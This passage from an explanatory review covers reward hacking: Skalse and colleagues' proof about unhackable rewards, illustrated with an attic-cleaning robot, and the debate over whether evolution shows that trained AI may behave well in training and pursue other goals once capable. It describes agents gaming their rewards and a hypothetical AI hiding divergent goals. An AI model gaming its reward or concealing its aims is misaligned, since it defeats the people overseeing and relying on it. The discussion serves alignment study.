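where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first is the agent's reward and the second is what people want, a switch from π to π′ improves the reward and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

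Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two are unhackable, because a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the opposite.

Ignoring differences in value can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner and the robot gets 1 for each, the rewards are still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues say, roughly, that the details the reward leaves out must not matter more together than any single detail it includes.

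This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the reward that counts the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages a reward of 0.5 and half a room cleaned per day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets a reward of 0 but cleans one room per day. The first robot therefore gets more reward for less cleaning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable and neither treats all policies as equal, they must rank all policies identically. The simplest version of the proof allows policies that choose at random between two plans at the start. Some policy must be best under both rewards, and some policy worst under both. Each reward can be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose another policy then scores 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. An agent that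 follows the best policy with probability 0.5 and the worst one otherwise scores 0.5 under both. This mixture scores higher than the other policy under the first reward but lower under the second, so the rewards are hackable. Any difference between a policy's two scores allows a mixture like this, so unhackable rewards must give every policy the same score after rescaling, and their rankings must match.

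The argument depends only on expected scores, so it also applies when the second score is fitness over a whole life. If a reward ranks some policies differently from fitness, and doesn't score all policies equally, some possible agent can hack it. Classic reward shaping avoids this because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a reward for novelty or for opening boxes helps a limited agent because it ranks behaviour differently from fitness, so selection cannot make such a reward safe for every agent.

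The result still holds if we consider only good policies. It applies to any set of policies that contains a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely. Two such sets are the policies that earn close to the highest possible reward and the policies that are nearly deterministic.

For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, however, every reward has another reward that is unhackable with respect to it and ranks the policies differently. The two rewards may only be able to differ slightly. In a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, the second reward can treat only one pair of policies as equal without treating all four as equal. An outer loop also tests a finite number of policies, so a reward may be unhackable on that set, but the next agent to learn from the reward will probably learn a policy outside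 it.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable reward may never lead to gaming in practice. A robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward ranks the two wrongly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which covers only rewards that correlate with the true objective under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this weaker sense.

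An outer loop makes a similar comparison, but it measures the policy its learner found, not the best policy for the reward. These policies can differ greatly, as they do for the agent that looks one action ahead under reward C. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a safe setting, then checking it before use. An agent that stops learning after the check can't discover new ways to game the reward, although it may still meet situations the check didn't include.

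### Agents that treat reward as evidence

The definitions above assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that animals and people instead treat a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which they try to estimate and pursue. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it. On this view, an agent that pursues basic value would have no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because it would know that the resulting evidence was false, much as people disregard an optical illusion once they understand it.

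This would prevent the crudest forms of gaming only if the signal is right on average. As de Font-Reaulx notes, learning does not converge on the right values if the hidden quantity is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. The forager drawn to worthless sap has this problem, and it would need another source of information about what sweetness was supposed to indicate.

### What evolution implies for AI training

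Natural selection is the longest search over reward functions, and researchers disagree about what it implies for AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a general concern that training may produce a model with its own goal, which may match the training objective only in situations like those in training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, use humans as their main example. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans came to want sweet food and sex, which led to descendants at the time. They later became clever enough to invent ice cream and contraception, and few people now try to have as many descendants as possible. On this view, skills carry over to new situations because false beliefs make plans fail everywhere, but nothing in a new situation corrects a goal that suited only the old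 one. An AI could likewise behave well in training and pursue something else once it became more capable.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that people today did not grow up among their ancestors and then move to the modern world, since each person learns from scratch. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two models trained separately on different data, not like one model that changed its behaviour after training. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that evolution could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, while developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it. Evolution also could not directly reward having descendants as a goal, because early humans had no such concept, whereas human values appear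 throughout AI models' training data.

Pope's other main argument is that evolution and AI developers use the two loops differently. Evolution adjusts the genome once per generation, and he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time. He considers the gap between human desires and reproductive success a predictable result of this difference in update rates. AI developers train the model itself, and he argues that they would waste computation if they used most of it to train learners that they deleted after each step of an outer search.

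This is a good reason not to apply the lesson of evolution directly to ordinary training. But searches for reward functions and update rules do have the structure Pope describes, in which an outer loop starts new learners and passes information to them only through the reward or rule. Training a new agent on an evolved reward in a new world counts as a separate run in Pope's sense, and the agent can still game the reward. The imbalance between the loops is smaller than in evolution, however, since even the longest agent lifetimes in the search for Learned Policy Gradient contained only tens of thousands of updates. DeepMind's later results with DiscoRL also suggest that two-loop training can be more competitive than Pope expected in 2023.

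In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about everything else. Pope replied in a comment that the *Response* had misunderstood him. He thinks attempts to defend the analogy between evolution and AI development for other questions also fail, because the causes at work in AI development are different.

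In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes this account of humans, arguing that human intelligence was an enormous success when judged by reproduction. He says that if clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of earlier ones that died out. As with the comparison of rewards B and C, his argument depends on the period over which one counts. A growing population shows that human desires have led people to reproduce so far, but not that they will keep doing so as technology changes.

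*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Dogs adapted to the environments people made for them, and AI models similarly learn behaviour that suits their training situations, without adopting the abstract goal of maximising reward. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says researchers no longer need the analogy, because experiments on trained AI systems provide better evidence of how behaviour carries over to new situations.

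Byrnes also considers evolution a poor model of how people will build AI, since programmers write the reward function themselves, but he does not find this reassuring. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that the reward function is a tiny part of the code with an enormous influence on behaviour. For example, reversing its sign in a board-game program produces an expert at losing. He argues that nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful agent that learns by reinforcement, and he expects an agent with the wrong one to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

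He does see one encouraging example in evolution. *Reward Function Design* suggests that human social instincts show some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. These instincts evolved without kindness as a target, in animals that lived in groups and depended on each other. An outer loop might find something similar if its agents lived in comparable conditions. However, the cooperative rewards that evolved in Cleanup and Harvest survived only when the experimenters arranged the groups or the scoring to protect them.
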